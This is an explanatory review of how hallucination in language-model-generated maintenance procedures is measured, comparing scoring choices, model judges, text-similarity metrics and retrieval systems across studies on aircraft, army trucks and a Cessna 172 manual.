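# Hallucination in safety-critical procedures written by language models: how it is measured and why accuracy figures are hard to compare

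## What an accuracy figure for a generated procedure is made of

Language models produce text by predicting likely continuations, and companies have begun using them to write or look up maintenance procedures, fault diagnoses and other technical instructions. The models sometimes state false things fluently, which researchers call hallucination. A false value or missing step in a maintenance procedure can injure the person who follows it or damage the equipment, so several research teams have tried to measure how often models get such text right. The accuracy or hallucination percentages they report depend heavily on how each team counted.

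### A coating for titanium fasteners

An example from aircraft manufacturing shows why the counting is hard. *LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes asking an unnamed commercial model how to treat the surface of titanium fasteners for Boeing 787 fuselage assemblies. The model recommended 15 to 20 micrometres of electroless nickel plating, which is deposited from a chemical bath without electric current. Liu and colleagues call this a hallucination that violates three standards. By their account, the Chinese standard HB 8752-2023 forbids nickel on titanium fasteners because hydrogen can make the metal brittle. They add that AS9100D requires a ±5% tolerance on coating thickness, which the model left out, and that revision B of a NASA corrosion standard limits hydrogen to 0.5 parts per million.

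The public records of these standards do not support the citations. HB 8752-2023 is the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *General specification for molybdenum disulfide coating on fasteners for aircraft use* (2023). It covers a dry lubricant film and took effect in July 2024, although Liu and colleagues give the date as December 2023. They also cite a companion standard, HB 8751-2023, which the standards vendor Code of China lists as a specification for aluminium coating. SAE International's *AS9100D Quality Management Systems* (2016) is a management standard whose requirements are all "generic" and apply to any organization, whatever it makes, so it is unlikely to set a coating tolerance. NASA's *Corrosion Protection for Space Flight Hardware* (2022) is revision A, which NASA's catalogue shows as the active version. It includes electroless nickel among its standard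 metal finishes, but none of its 42 requirements sets a hydrogen limit.

The chemistry is also doubtful. Thoma (1985), in *Plating on Titanium Alloys*, found that titanium alloys took up excessive hydrogen only during chromium plating, and that a 20-micrometre layer of nickel under the chromium kept the hydrogen out.

Whether nickel is the right coating depends on Boeing's specification for the particular fastener and on where in the aircraft it sits. In 2011 FlightGlobal reported that Boeing was replacing thousands of fastener joints in each 787's wings because an improper coating meant they did not meet lightning-protection rules. A European specification published by BSI, for aluminium-pigmented coatings on titanium and other metals, expressly excludes lightning-strike applications. So the model's answer may well be wrong for this aircraft, but the reasons Liu and colleagues give do not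 show that it is, and anyone who graded the answer against those reasons would be using a faulty answer key.

### What a procedure contains, and how it fails

In a guide for procedure writers at Sandia National Laboratories, Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte describe a technical procedure as a series of steps for operating, maintaining or testing a system or component. The procedure organization page of the US Department of Energy's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1998, now archived) lists other parts of the document, including the revision status, precautions and limitations, actions to complete beforehand, and acceptance criteria, which are the results that show the job was done correctly. A sample step in the same guide has the worker check that a gas regulator will hold 35 psig, with an acceptable range of 30 to 40.

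The position of a warning or step matters as well as its content. The guide's page on action steps with warnings, cautions and notes places each warning immediately before the step it applies to. It also cites an industry study that traced a quarter of human-performance events to a failure to give proper warnings. US airworthiness rules for large aircraft, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require maintenance instructions to give the order and method for removing and replacing parts, with any necessary precautions.

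A small invented procedure will serve for the rest of this discussion. It tells a worker how to change the oil filter on a hydraulic pump:

1. Shut off the pump and open the bleed valve until the gauge reads zero.
2. Unscrew the filter bowl and fit a new filter.
3. Tighten the bowl to 25 N·m.

A model can get this procedure wrong in at least five ways. It can invent content, such as an instruction to coat the threads with sealant. It can give a wrong value, such as a torque of 52 N·m (newton-metres). It can put the steps in the wrong order, such as removing the bowl before releasing the pressure. It can omit the bleed valve. It can also give an instruction that is correct for different equipment, since 25 N·m may suit a steel bowl but crack an aluminium one. This last error is hard to catch because a reviewer who looks the value up will find it in a genuine manual.

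### Writing from memory and writing from documents

A model that writes the filter procedure without any documents relies on its parameters, the numbers its developers adjusted in training until it predicted text well. It produces one word or piece of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. If the manuals in its training text usually give 25 N·m after "tighten the bowl to", the model will probably write 25 N·m, whichever pump the worker has.

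Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, attribute industrial hallucinations to the scarcity of proprietary and specialist material in training text. In their account, a model fills the gaps by analogy with related equipment, and it can infer tolerances and fault codes from which words tend to occur together. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the output, makes answers more repeatable but doesn't correct a wrong or outdated association, which the model will then repeat more consistently.

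Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model draw on supplied documents when it writes an answer. An engineer first splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages that most resemble it and adds them to the model's input. The model can then take a torque value from the manual itself, and a reviewer can check the answer against the passage.

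The quality of the answer then depends on the collection and the search. The collection may hold a superseded edition, and the search may return the page for a similar pump or a passage that begins just after the warning. The language model may also depart from a correct passage. Freeman and colleagues, of the heating and cooling manufacturer Trane Technologies, consider a search index impractical for narrow industrial fields because the same words and acronyms have several meanings there. In their deployment, which did not use RAG, a model interpreted abbreviations for air-conditioning parts differently from one session to the next, and its diagnoses often referred to the wrong physical component.

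### What counts as a hallucination

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word "hallucination" first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Researchers on automatic summarisation then refined it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained a span of words that the input document did not support, even if the words were true.

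In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji and colleagues (2022) make the now usual distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the manual gives 25 N·m and the model writes 52, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the model adds "wear gloves" and the manual doesn't mention gloves, it is extrinsic. That advice is sensible, and Ji and colleagues point out that extrinsic hallucinations are not always errors.

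Omission falls outside both categories, because each describes words in the output and a missing step leaves no words to examine. By the summarisation definition, leaving the bleed valve out of a filter procedure is not a hallucination. Freeman and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they gave a model long prompts with many requirements. The model left some of them out without flagging it and returned documents that looked complete.

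Later definitions again change what counts as hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, keeps the two terms but compares extrinsic content with the model's training data instead of the source document. It also separates hallucination from factual error, so an answer that has become false because the world changed does not count as hallucination. Under this definition, a torque value that the manufacturer has since withdrawn would not count, even though using it could strip a thread. Freeman and colleagues use a broader definition that covers anything fluent but factually incorrect or inconsistent with its context, which would presumably include the withdrawn value.

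For procedures, a practical definition of hallucination is content that a model states as fact but is false or unsupported by the source it should follow, with omissions counted separately. Any error, including an omission, is dangerous if following the output could cause injury or serious damage. Neither count measures this danger, and many hallucinations, such as a wrong part name or a made-up document title, would cause no such harm.

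### Six choices behind the figure

Suppose a model returns steps 2 and 3 of the filter procedure word for word but shortens step 1 to "Shut off the pump." A worker who follows this version will unscrew the bowl while the oil in it is still under pressure. The output's score depends on six choices: the source documents, the test items, the unit of scoring, the reference answer, the grader and the averaging method.

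Take the source documents. If the manufacturer has since switched to an aluminium bowl, the current manual might give 15 N·m. Against the old edition the model has two steps right out of three, and against the current one it has one. Readers can only judge this if they know which documents a study used. Liu and colleagues drew their benchmark from textbooks and industry guidelines and have withheld the list for the time being, on the grounds that this keeps the evaluation fair. (The old edition applies in what follows.)

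The test items determine which of the model's abilities are tested. This model would get full marks on a question about the torque alone. It might also get full marks on a multiple-choice question about what the gauge should read before the bowl comes off, since a model can pick "zero" from a list and still leave the bleed valve out when it writes the procedure. Liu and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, each with six options and one or more correct answers. Their scores therefore measure how well models recognise facts, and are only indirect evidence of how well models write instructions.

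The unit of scoring is whatever the evaluator counts as right or wrong. The manual's procedure contains six facts: shut off the pump, bleed it to zero, unscrew the bowl, fit a new filter, tighten the bowl, and use a torque of 25 N·m. The same output has four defensible scores, depending on the unit.

| Unit counted | Right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that the output states | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Facts that the manual requires | 5 of 6 | 83% |
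| Steps | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Whole procedures | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Converting accuracy from one unit to another, such as from single items to whole procedures, takes more information than papers usually give. Freeman and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that if each item is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* items are right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% per item, a ten-item output is flawless about 35% of the time. They caution that model errors are not independent and suggest that clustering can push the figure below 35%, but if the per-item rate stays at 90%, clustering raises it. A per-item accuracy of 90% is compatible with anything from 0% of ten-item procedures being right, if each contains exactly one error, to 90%, if all ten items always fail together.

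Liu and colleagues scored their questions in two ways. For the accuracy figure, an answer counts as correct only if the model selects all the correct options and no others. The points system gives +1 for each correct option selected and −3 for each incorrect one, to discourage guessing. The two methods ranked GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4o differently on questions about aerospace materials. GLM-4-Plus had the higher accuracy, 35.89% against 32.00%, but averaged −0.06 points per question against GPT-4o's 0.34. Under the points system, a model that leaves out a correct option loses only the point it would have earned. Scored fact by fact on the same scale, the filter procedure without its bleed valve would get 5 points out of 6, while a complete version with a wrong torque would get 2.

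All of these scores depend on the reference answer mentioning the bleed valve. Someone condensing the manual into a short key could easily write "shut off the pump, change the filter, tighten to 25 N·m", and the dangerous output would then get a perfect score. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a Gemini model from Google wrote the questions and the answer keys. It produced about 7,500 questions, and experts reviewed about 300 of them, or 4%. The models were then tested on 2,480 questions, and another Gemini model scored highest, with 50.75%. That may be a coincidence, but with so little review it is hard to rule out that the key favours Gemini models, and the trouble with the fastener citations is a reason to want more checking.

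A person or a program then has to compare the output with the reference. Text-similarity scores do this by formula. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares learned numerical representations of the words. A simple version counts the words that two texts share, calculates what fraction of each text they make up, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. The model's procedure has 19 words, all of them among the manual's 29, and scores 79%. A safe paraphrase that leaves nothing out scores 55%: "Turn the pump off. Bleed the line down to 0 on the gauge. Remove the bowl, swap the filter, then torque the bowl to 25 N·m."

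A model judge is a language model that receives the output, marking instructions and often the reference answer, and returns a verdict. The verdict depends heavily on the instructions. A competent judge asked whether every statement agrees with the manual should pass the dangerous procedure, because every statement does, but a judge asked whether anything is missing should fail it. Human graders face the same ambiguity, and two engineers may resolve it differently.

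Finally, an accuracy figure depends on how the evaluator averages the scores. Suppose a model gets two of three steps right in one procedure and all 27 steps right in another. Pooling the steps gives 29 right out of 30, or 97%. Averaging the two procedures' step scores gives 83%, and the share of procedures without an error is 50%.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count answers they could not read. In Liu and colleagues' test, an experimental Gemini model printed its reasoning along with its answers, which disrupted the software collecting the results, and only 717 of its 2,480 answers were recorded. Liu and colleagues warn readers to treat its scores with caution. Its reported overall average of 0.16 points divides its 398 points by all 2,480 questions; dividing by the recorded answers would give 0.56. For the aircraft assembly questions, the reported average of 0.24 instead divides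 53 points by the 222 recorded answers; dividing by all 1,600 questions would give 0.03.

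## Army truck fault codes, with hallucination rates of 94% and 0.14% for the same model

In a test of fault diagnosis for army trucks, one language model had a hallucination rate of 94.4% when it answered in its own words and 0.14% when it had to choose from a list. Lukens, Bishof and colleagues reported both figures in *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, presented at the 2025 annual conference of the PHM Society, an association for engineers who predict and diagnose equipment failures. The team had learned from an earlier project that expert checking took too much time and money to repeat at every design step, so they wanted a test that software could score.

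### Three hundred complaints about a truck

The test uses a 1998 US Army operator's manual for light and medium trucks. The manual lists 224 malfunctions, each with a troubleshooting procedure, under 22 systems such as the engine and the electrics. Lukens and colleagues call the malfunctions fault codes, although they are listed as short phrases such as "ENGINE OVERHEATS".

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the 300 observations used in the test, and no real drivers took part. For each observation, the team drew a fault code at random, gave GPT-4.1 the manual's text about it, and had the model write something an operator might report. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then suggested faults that could explain the observation, usually five. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged the suggestions. In a separate call, it received the observation, the true fault code and the suggestions, and marked each suggestion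 true or false.

The team ran GPT-3.5 Turbo without the manual and with three versions of RAG, which supplied raw manual text, cleaned text or a table arranged by fault code. The model wrote its suggestions freely in one task, as a chatbot would, and had to pick from the manual's 224 codes in the other.

### How a plausible cause became a hallucination

In the free-text task, Lukens and colleagues counted a suggestion as a hallucination if no fault code in the manual resembled it closely enough. (Their written definition is the wrong way round, as the share of suggestions that do appear in the manual, but the figures make sense only as the share that don't.)

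They tested resemblance with a function from the programming language Python that compares strings of characters. It finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, then looks for more shared runs on either side. Van Zonneveld's *Python's difflib.get_close_matches in TypeScript* reproduces the formula for the score, 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of characters in the shared runs and *T* is the combined length of the two strings. Identical strings score 1. The team required a score of at least 0.6, the default in the documentation for Python's *module difflib*, and they don't report adjusting it for fault codes.

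For one of the 300 observations, "a lot of water comes out when draining air tanks", the true code was "LARGE QUANTITY OF MOISTURE EXPELLED FROM AIR RESERVOIRS". Without the manual, GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested excessive moisture buildup in the air tanks, worn drain valves, leaking seals, clogged drain lines and a faulty compressor. A mechanic would probably recognise the moisture suggestion as the same fault, but its wording is very different from the true code's. The two have 98 characters combined, and the formula counts only 19 as shared, ignoring capitals and the final full stop, which gives a score of 2 × 19 / 98, or 0.39. The suggestion therefore counts as a hallucination unless its spelling is closer to one of the other 223 codes.

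The same rule can also pass a suggestion that means the opposite of the code. "Fuel gauge illuminates" would score about 0.8 against the real code "FUEL GAUGE DOES NOT ILLUMINATE".

Much of the 94.4% seems to come from a mismatch between the question and the answer key. The manual's codes describe what an operator sees, but the model was prompted for faults "which may contribute to the observed behavior", which is close to asking for causes. Lukens and colleagues took a random 20 of the 300 observations and sorted the model's suggestions into operator observations and possible causes. Without the manual, none of the 20 cases were classed as operator observations. The best RAG versions reached 20%, with hallucination rates between 77% and 79%. Lukens and colleagues write that they expected a very high rate from a model that had never received the list of codes.

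Once the model had the list, the rate fell to 0.14%, or about two suggestions in the whole test. The model nearly always copied a phrase from the list, but copying the wrong phrase every time would have produced the same rate. For 91 of the 300 observations, the true code was not among its suggestions. Neither rate is much use for estimating how often the model would send an operator to the wrong procedure.

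### What counts as a hit

A better measure for that purpose is the hit rate, the share of observations for which the list of suggestions includes the right fault. In the free-text task, only the judge could decide this, and it found a hit for 99.7% of observations (299 of 300) when the model worked without the manual. These were the same suggestions that had produced the 94.4% hallucination rate. Each list had five suggestions, and only about 84 of the 1,500 suggestions passed the string rule, so at most about 84 lists could have contained one that passed. For more than 200 observations, the judge must therefore have accepted a suggestion that counted as a hallucination under the string rule.

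Some of that credit was probably deserved, as with the moisture in the air tanks. But Lukens and colleagues concluded that the judge nearly always picked the closest suggestion, and they called it overly permissive. Nobody graded the free-text answers by hand, so the true hit rate is unknown.

In the list task the team could check the judge, because software can compare a chosen code with the true one exactly.

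| Configuration | True code among the suggestions | Hit according to the judge | Right system among the suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the manual | 69.6% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Model with raw manual text | 64.3% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Model with cleaned text | 62.3% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Model with table of codes | 57.3% | 84.7% | 90.7% |
| Retrieval without a language model | 86.3% | 97.3% | 95.7% |

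The judge overstated every configuration, and by different amounts. The excess was 11 points for retrieval alone and 27 points for the model with the table of codes. This matters more than a constant bias would, because it changes the ranking. Going by the judge, a developer would conclude that raw or cleaned manual text had improved the model's suggestions, when by exact comparison it had made them worse. For retrieval alone, the judge found 292 hits although only 287 lists named even the right system, so it must have accepted at least five codes from the wrong part of the truck. (A later section deals with the biases of model judges more generally.)

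The last column counts any code in the right one of the 22 systems as correct. By this measure, the score of the model without the manual rises from 69.6% to 87.0%, but its rank among the four language-model configurations falls from best to worst. Lukens and colleagues suggest that naming the system may be enough to put an operator on the right troubleshooting path. That seems reasonable if the operator reads through the system's section of the manual, but less so if software writes or displays a procedure for the code it picked. The manual has one code for a high engine temperature light that comes on and another for the same light failing to come on, and the two require quite different work.

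All the hit rates are also lenient because they count the right code anywhere in the list. An operator who tried the suggestions in order might carry out four irrelevant checks before reaching it. Lukens and colleagues suggest ranked scoring as an improvement for later work.

### The 96.2% "accuracy" belongs to the judge

The table of results for the list task also has an "accuracy" row, which gives 96.2% for the model without the manual. The paper doesn't define this row, but readers can work out its meaning from the figures beside it. They could easily take it for the share of faults diagnosed correctly, but that would be hard to reconcile with the hit rate of 69.6%.

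If those figures, a precision of 79.3% and a recall of 99.5%, describe the judge's marks on single suggestions, the total number of suggestions can be estimated. The true code appeared in 209 of the 300 lists, and a recall of 99.5% means that the judge marked 208 of those 209 codes true. At a precision of 79.3%, it must have marked 262 suggestions true in all, so it wrongly approved 54. With the one it missed, that makes 55 mistakes. If those are 3.8% of all suggestions, there were about 1,450, or just under five for each observation. The same calculation gives about 1,500 for the other configurations.

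The 96.2% figure is the share of individual suggestions that the judge marked correctly. Most suggestions in any list of five are wrong, so a judge that marked every suggestion false without reading it would have scored about 86%.

### Search without a language model

The best configuration chose codes by search instead of with a language model. A small encoder turned the observation and the manual's entries into lists of numbers, and the search returned the codes whose numbers were closest to the observation's. It found the true code for 86.3% of observations, against 69.6% for the best language-model configuration, and took 117 seconds per 100 observations instead of 301 or more. Its hallucination rate was zero because the search could only return existing codes.

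The result depends on how the team made the observations. GPT-4.1 wrote them with access to the manual's text, and some stay close to its wording, such as "cab does not raise" for "Cab Will Not Raise". Search does well on such pairs, but real drivers may describe faults in words further from the manual's. The comparison also uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old in 2025. Current models would probably choose better from a list of 224 phrases, so the ranking may not hold for them.

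Search missed the true code for 41 observations, and at least some of the language-model configurations did better on 30 of these. A developer who could always tell which method to trust would therefore get up to 96.3% of observations right overall, 10 points more than with search alone. In one case, an operator reported that the temperature gauge "rises into the red zone during operation". Search returned five codes, mostly about temperature indicators and gauges, but not the true one, "ENGINE OVERHEATS", which GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first.

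In this example the language model recognised what a paraphrase meant and picked from the list without writing anything. That suggests using a language model to find the right page of a manual and then showing the reader the page itself.

### Finding the page instead of writing it

One reason to show the original words is that a paraphrase can change what a rule requires. *IPM Shall be machined* (2026) describes an oil platform worker who asks what to do with forged piston surfaces. Under the company's rulebook, surfaces in contact with hydraulic oil "shall be machined". A model's answer changes this to "should be machined", which reads well and would pass most checks of meaning. But in that rulebook "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so the answer makes a compulsory step optional.

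Aircraft maintenance is stricter still, since technicians have to work from the certified manual even if a paraphrase would mean the same thing. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) describes a search system for maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) built around this rule. A search program compares the technician's query with the titles of the manual's tasks and chapters and picks 50 candidates. A language model receives the query and the 50 titles and returns only a list of numbers that puts them in order. If its output isn't a valid list, the system uses the search program's order. The technician then opens the chosen task in the airline's official viewer.

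Jo tested the system on 49,643 queries that GPT-4o wrote for 8,229 tasks in Boeing 737 manuals, many with deliberate typing errors. With the best model, the right task came first for 79.2% of queries and in the top five for 91.6%. Without the language model, the figures for the same search were 60.7% and 85.3%. Unlike in the truck test, the language model clearly helped, mostly by moving the right task from lower in the top five to first place.

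Jo also ran a trial with ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline, who searched in English and in Korean. The right task was in the top ten for 179 of 197 searches, or 90.9%. Jo takes this as confirmation of the 91.6% from the written queries, but that figure was for the top five, where the technicians' rate was 86.3%. The trial was also easier than real work because each participant received the official title of the task, rephrased it in everyday language, and then checked whether that title appeared in the results. Someone with a real fault doesn't know the title in advance and could open a similar one by mistake.

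A search took 18 seconds on average. The technicians estimated that finding a task by their usual method takes about 6 minutes, and that it took them about 15 minutes when they were junior. Jo couldn't time the usual method directly, but even if those estimates are several times too high, the search is still much faster.

### Copying a passage out of the manual

Jo's system leaves the technician to find the answer on the page. In *SEBRAG*, Signé, Belkacem and colleagues (2025) tried to return only the relevant words, still without letting the model write them. They number every word in the retrieved passages before the model receives them. The model answers by naming a passage and the positions of two words in it, and a separate program copies out the text from the first to the last.

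To see whether models can do this at all, the team gave them an exact phrase and asked them only to locate it. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 model returned exactly the right text 76% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so 59% of the time. Without the word numbers, neither got above 6%. In the other cases, the text may still be genuine but start or stop in the wrong place. In the oil filter procedure, a copy that began a few words late could omit "open the bleed valve" but include "until the gauge reads zero".

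For the main test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 100 questions about the maintenance manual of a light sport aircraft, and the team checked them by hand. With Llama, the better method depended on the metric. Ordinary RAG came closer to the reference answers than extraction did, scoring 0.458 against 0.369 on one version of ROUGE. Extraction did better on HHEM, a trained model that estimates how consistent an answer is with its source, scoring 0.939 against 0.836.

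The measures of hallucination also disagreed with each other. In a version of the test where the retrieved passages always contained the answer, extraction with Llama raised the HHEM score from 0.920 to 0.943. But it lowered a model judge's score, the share of an answer's claims that the passages support, from 0.921 to 0.896. Since the program copies every word from the manual, a perfect measure of unsupported content should give extraction a score at or very near 1, so part of the shortfall is probably error in the measures. Signé and colleagues found a clear case of such error. All six combinations of model and method correctly answered a question about how to move the aircraft on the ground, but the judge marked three of the six answers as hallucinated.

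### The errors that remain

Copied text can still be incomplete. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for hospital guidelines, in which the model returns line numbers and a program prints those lines. The researchers instructed the model to include a line whenever it was unsure. Clinicians graded the answers to 96 questions and found no major omissions, but 6.2% of the answers had major additions and 4.2% were irrelevant.

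The team also tried the opposite instruction, asking for the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question and include anything critical to safety. Major omissions rose from 0% to 16.7%. For pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, one answer gave the core treatment but left out the stomach-protecting drug that the guideline prescribes with it. The drug was missing even though the instruction explicitly asked for safety-critical content, and every sentence returned could have been genuine. The three graders overlapped on only 12 questions and fully agreed about completeness on six of them, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase is too large for that to explain.

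A system can also return the wrong passage in full. The remaining failures in Jo's work include tasks with nearly identical titles, and the manuals contain pairs such as "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal". Signé and colleagues warn that their method cannot decline to answer. If the search finds only passages without the answer, the model must still select some text, and the technician gets an official-looking extract about another subject.

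A system may retrieve the right passage from an old edition of the manual. Jo reduces this risk by sending the technician to the official viewer, where the text is as current as the airline keeps it. But the system rebuilds its own index only once per manual revision, so a search would miss any task added in between. A system that prints the text itself doesn't have the safeguard of the official viewer. Lukens and colleagues say that their 1998 manual is outdated and unauthorised, yet a program that copied from it word for word would have a hallucination rate of zero.

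The passage can also be current and correct, but for a different aircraft. Two aircraft of the same type may have different parts, and Jo lists configuration among the things the search doesn't yet take into account. As with the torque for the wrong filter bowl, the error is hard to notice because the technician is looking at a certified page with the right title. None of these three search and extraction studies measures how often this error happens.

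### Answers that no manual contains

Copying works only if someone has already written the answer down. Signé and colleagues' method returns a single passage, so it can't yet answer a question that depends on two sections of the manual. Other questions have no approved text to copy. For example, a maintenance planner may want to know what is going wrong with a particular pump, when the evidence is spread across old work orders, meter readings and a list of the ways such pumps fail.

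*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that writes summaries of this kind. Ordinary software condenses the records into a set of facts, and a language model writes the assessment and recommendations from those facts. Practitioners told the team that collecting and comparing the records by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes per machine, so they can regularly review only a small fraction of their machines. The system takes 15 to 30 seconds, although a person still has to check the result.

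O'Donncha and colleagues report that the supplied records did not support between 0.2% and 0.8% of the system's statements, as judged mainly by Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. For the full version of the system, their text gives 0.8% but their table gives 0.2%. These figures look similar to the 0.14% from the truck test but measure something different. Under the truck test's string rule, nearly every sentence in these summaries would count as a hallucination, because hardly any would resemble a fault code.

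## Cessna 172 manual answers scored by text similarity

When a manual contains the answer, software can score a model's text by comparing it with a reference answer taken from that manual. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Technician Search Burden* for a system that answers questions about maintaining the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. They reported 87.20% semantic similarity between its answers and the reference answers. This figure measures resemblance, so it doesn't mean that 87 of every 100 answers were correct. A procedure can resemble the manual's while leaving out the step that cuts the power.

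### From page images to an answer

The manual has 961 pages, and technicians often need its diagrams and tables as well as its text. Ha and colleagues therefore stored each page as an image. A small model called ColQwen2 turns each patch of a page image and each word of a technician's question into a list of numbers. For each page, the search finds the patch that best matches each word and combines these matches into a score. It returns the five pages with the highest scores. GPT-4.1 receives these five images with the question and writes the answer. Without a graphics processor, the search took about 12 seconds and the writing about 5, and each answer cost just under one US cent.

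### Questions written with the manual open

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the test. Its prompt was to read the manual and write 100 questions for each of four groups of chapters, divided equally between procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications. Claude also gave a reference answer and its source page for each of the 400 questions. Two maintenance researchers and two certified mechanics with Cessna 172 experience then reviewed the questions and answers, which is far more checking than the aerospace benchmark received. The paper doesn't report how many items the reviewers changed, although it mentions several typographical errors.

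As in the truck test, the questions use the manual's wording, which makes the relevant pages easier to find than in real work. For example, one question is about which figure shows the weatherstrip installation, "including the 0.25-inch notch location at the door low point". A technician fixing a draughty door is unlikely to know about the notch. Every question also has an answer in the manual, so the test can't show whether the system would report that an answer is missing.

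The questions about cautions have a more serious problem, because only someone who already knows that a caution exists would ask them. One asks what note applies to two-piece fuel injection nozzles when someone removes them for cleaning. A technician who doesn't know about the note would just ask how to clean the nozzles, and would be at risk if the answer left it out. Measuring that risk would require checking the answers to the procedural questions for missing cautions, which Ha and colleagues don't report doing.

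### Whether the search found the page

The team scored the search and the written answers separately. For the search, they used recall at *k*, the share of a question's relevant pages that appear among the first *k* results. The reported figure is the average over all questions, and a question with only one relevant page scores either 0 or 100%.

| Question type | Recall at 1 | Recall at 3 | Recall at 5 |
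|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.5% | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| Diagrams | 47.3% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Specifications | 77.5% | 95.0% | 100% |
| All 400 questions | 68.95% | 88.12% | 93.37% |

(The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 92.87%, but 93.37% agrees with the averages for the four question types.)

Diagrams did worst, probably because many have few words on them for the search to match. In one failure, the correct figure was titled "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation", which didn't include the name of the instrument in the question. The search returned text about the instrument instead.

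Some questions must have more than one relevant page, because the average for 100 single-page questions would be a whole-number percentage, not 47.3%. Finding half the pages of a procedure scores 50%, whether the missing half holds a parts list or a warning. ColQwen2 also treats every page as a separate document, so its search doesn't account for procedures that continue on the next page. One question was about the caution that applies when installing a particular avionics unit. The search returned page 333 of the file, where the procedure starts, but missed the caution on page 336, which follows two pages of figures.

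### How BERTScore compares two texts

Recall at *k* shows only whether GPT-4.1 received the right page. To score what it wrote, the team took 25 questions of each type and compared GPT-4.1's answers with Claude's reference answers using BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed as an improvement on counting shared words. The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model, here RoBERTa, splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it.
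2. For token *i* of the reference and token *j* of the answer, the software calculates the cosine similarity *s*ᵢⱼ of their two lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction.
3. It finds the best match for each of the reference's *m* tokens and averages them to get recall, *R* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ. Doing the same for the answer's *n* tokens gives precision, *P* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ.
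4. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, *F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

(This recall is about words and has nothing to do with recall at *k*.)

Suppose the oil filter manual's instruction is "Tighten the bowl to 25 N·m" and a model writes 52 instead of 25. If each of the six words counts as one token, the five unchanged words match perfectly, and 25 and 52 have a similarity of 0.9, then precision, recall and *F*₁ are all 5.9/6, or 0.98. Over the whole 29-word procedure, the same mistake gives 28.9/29, or 0.997. The wrong value would damage the thread in either case, but it lowers the score less in a longer procedure.

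None of these steps checks whether an answer is correct. The 87.20% is the average *F*₁ of 100 answers and could come from 100 correct answers worded differently from the reference or from a mix of correct and wrong ones.

The scale is also misleading, because even poor answers get high scores. According to release notes for the BERTScore software, reproduced by the package-tracking site PyUp, good and bad examples get very similar scores with RoBERTa models. The software can therefore rescale scores as (*F*₁ − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score for pairs of unrelated sentences. An example in the software's documentation, *bert score*, rescales 0.959 to 0.759, which implies a *b* of about 0.83. If Ha and colleagues used the same default model without rescaling, which seems likely from their figures although they don't say, their 0.872 would become about 0.24. Few readers would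 mistake this rescaled score for the share of correct answers, which it doesn't measure either.

### A correct torque with a below-average score

The reference answer to a specification question about the torque range for a half-inch steel tube fitting is "450 to 500 inch-pounds". GPT-4.1 gave that range but also repeated the question and cited the table it used. Its answer scored 0.8661, slightly below the average for all 100 answers, because the extra words have nothing to match in such a short reference and so lower the precision. The same sentence with the wrong range would probably have scored almost as high.

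The answer about the weatherstrip scored 0.8986, the highest of the paper's four examples. GPT-4.1 replied that the notch appears in "Figure 201, View B-B" on the first image. The reference answer also gives the sheet, section and page. Ha and colleagues point out elsewhere that every chapter of this manual has a Figure 201, so without these details, a technician who has only the written answer and not the retrieved page may open the wrong figure.

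Average similarity by question type didn't track search quality. Specification questions had the lowest average, 0.863, although the search found the right page for every one of them. Diagram and procedure questions both averaged about 0.866, even though their recall at five pages differed by 11 points. Differences in the length and style of the reference answers seem to affect the score more than whether GPT-4.1 had the right page.

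### Removing the antenna with the power on

Ha and colleagues describe a badly wrong answer to a question about how to remove a VHF antenna, which the aircraft uses for radio communication. The search missed page 337, which has the instructions, and returned page 338, which has only a drawing of the antenna, and four other pages. GPT-4.1 wrote a procedure without the instructions.

| Step | Reference answer | GPT-4.1's answer |
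|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set the MASTER switch to OFF | Disconnect the coaxial connector from the base of the antenna |
| 2 | Remove the four screws and washers that hold the antenna to the top of the fuselage | Remove the mounting screws and washers |
| 3 | Pull the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect the coaxial connector | Lift off the antenna, with its gasket if that comes too |
| 4 | | Remove the gasket if it is still there |
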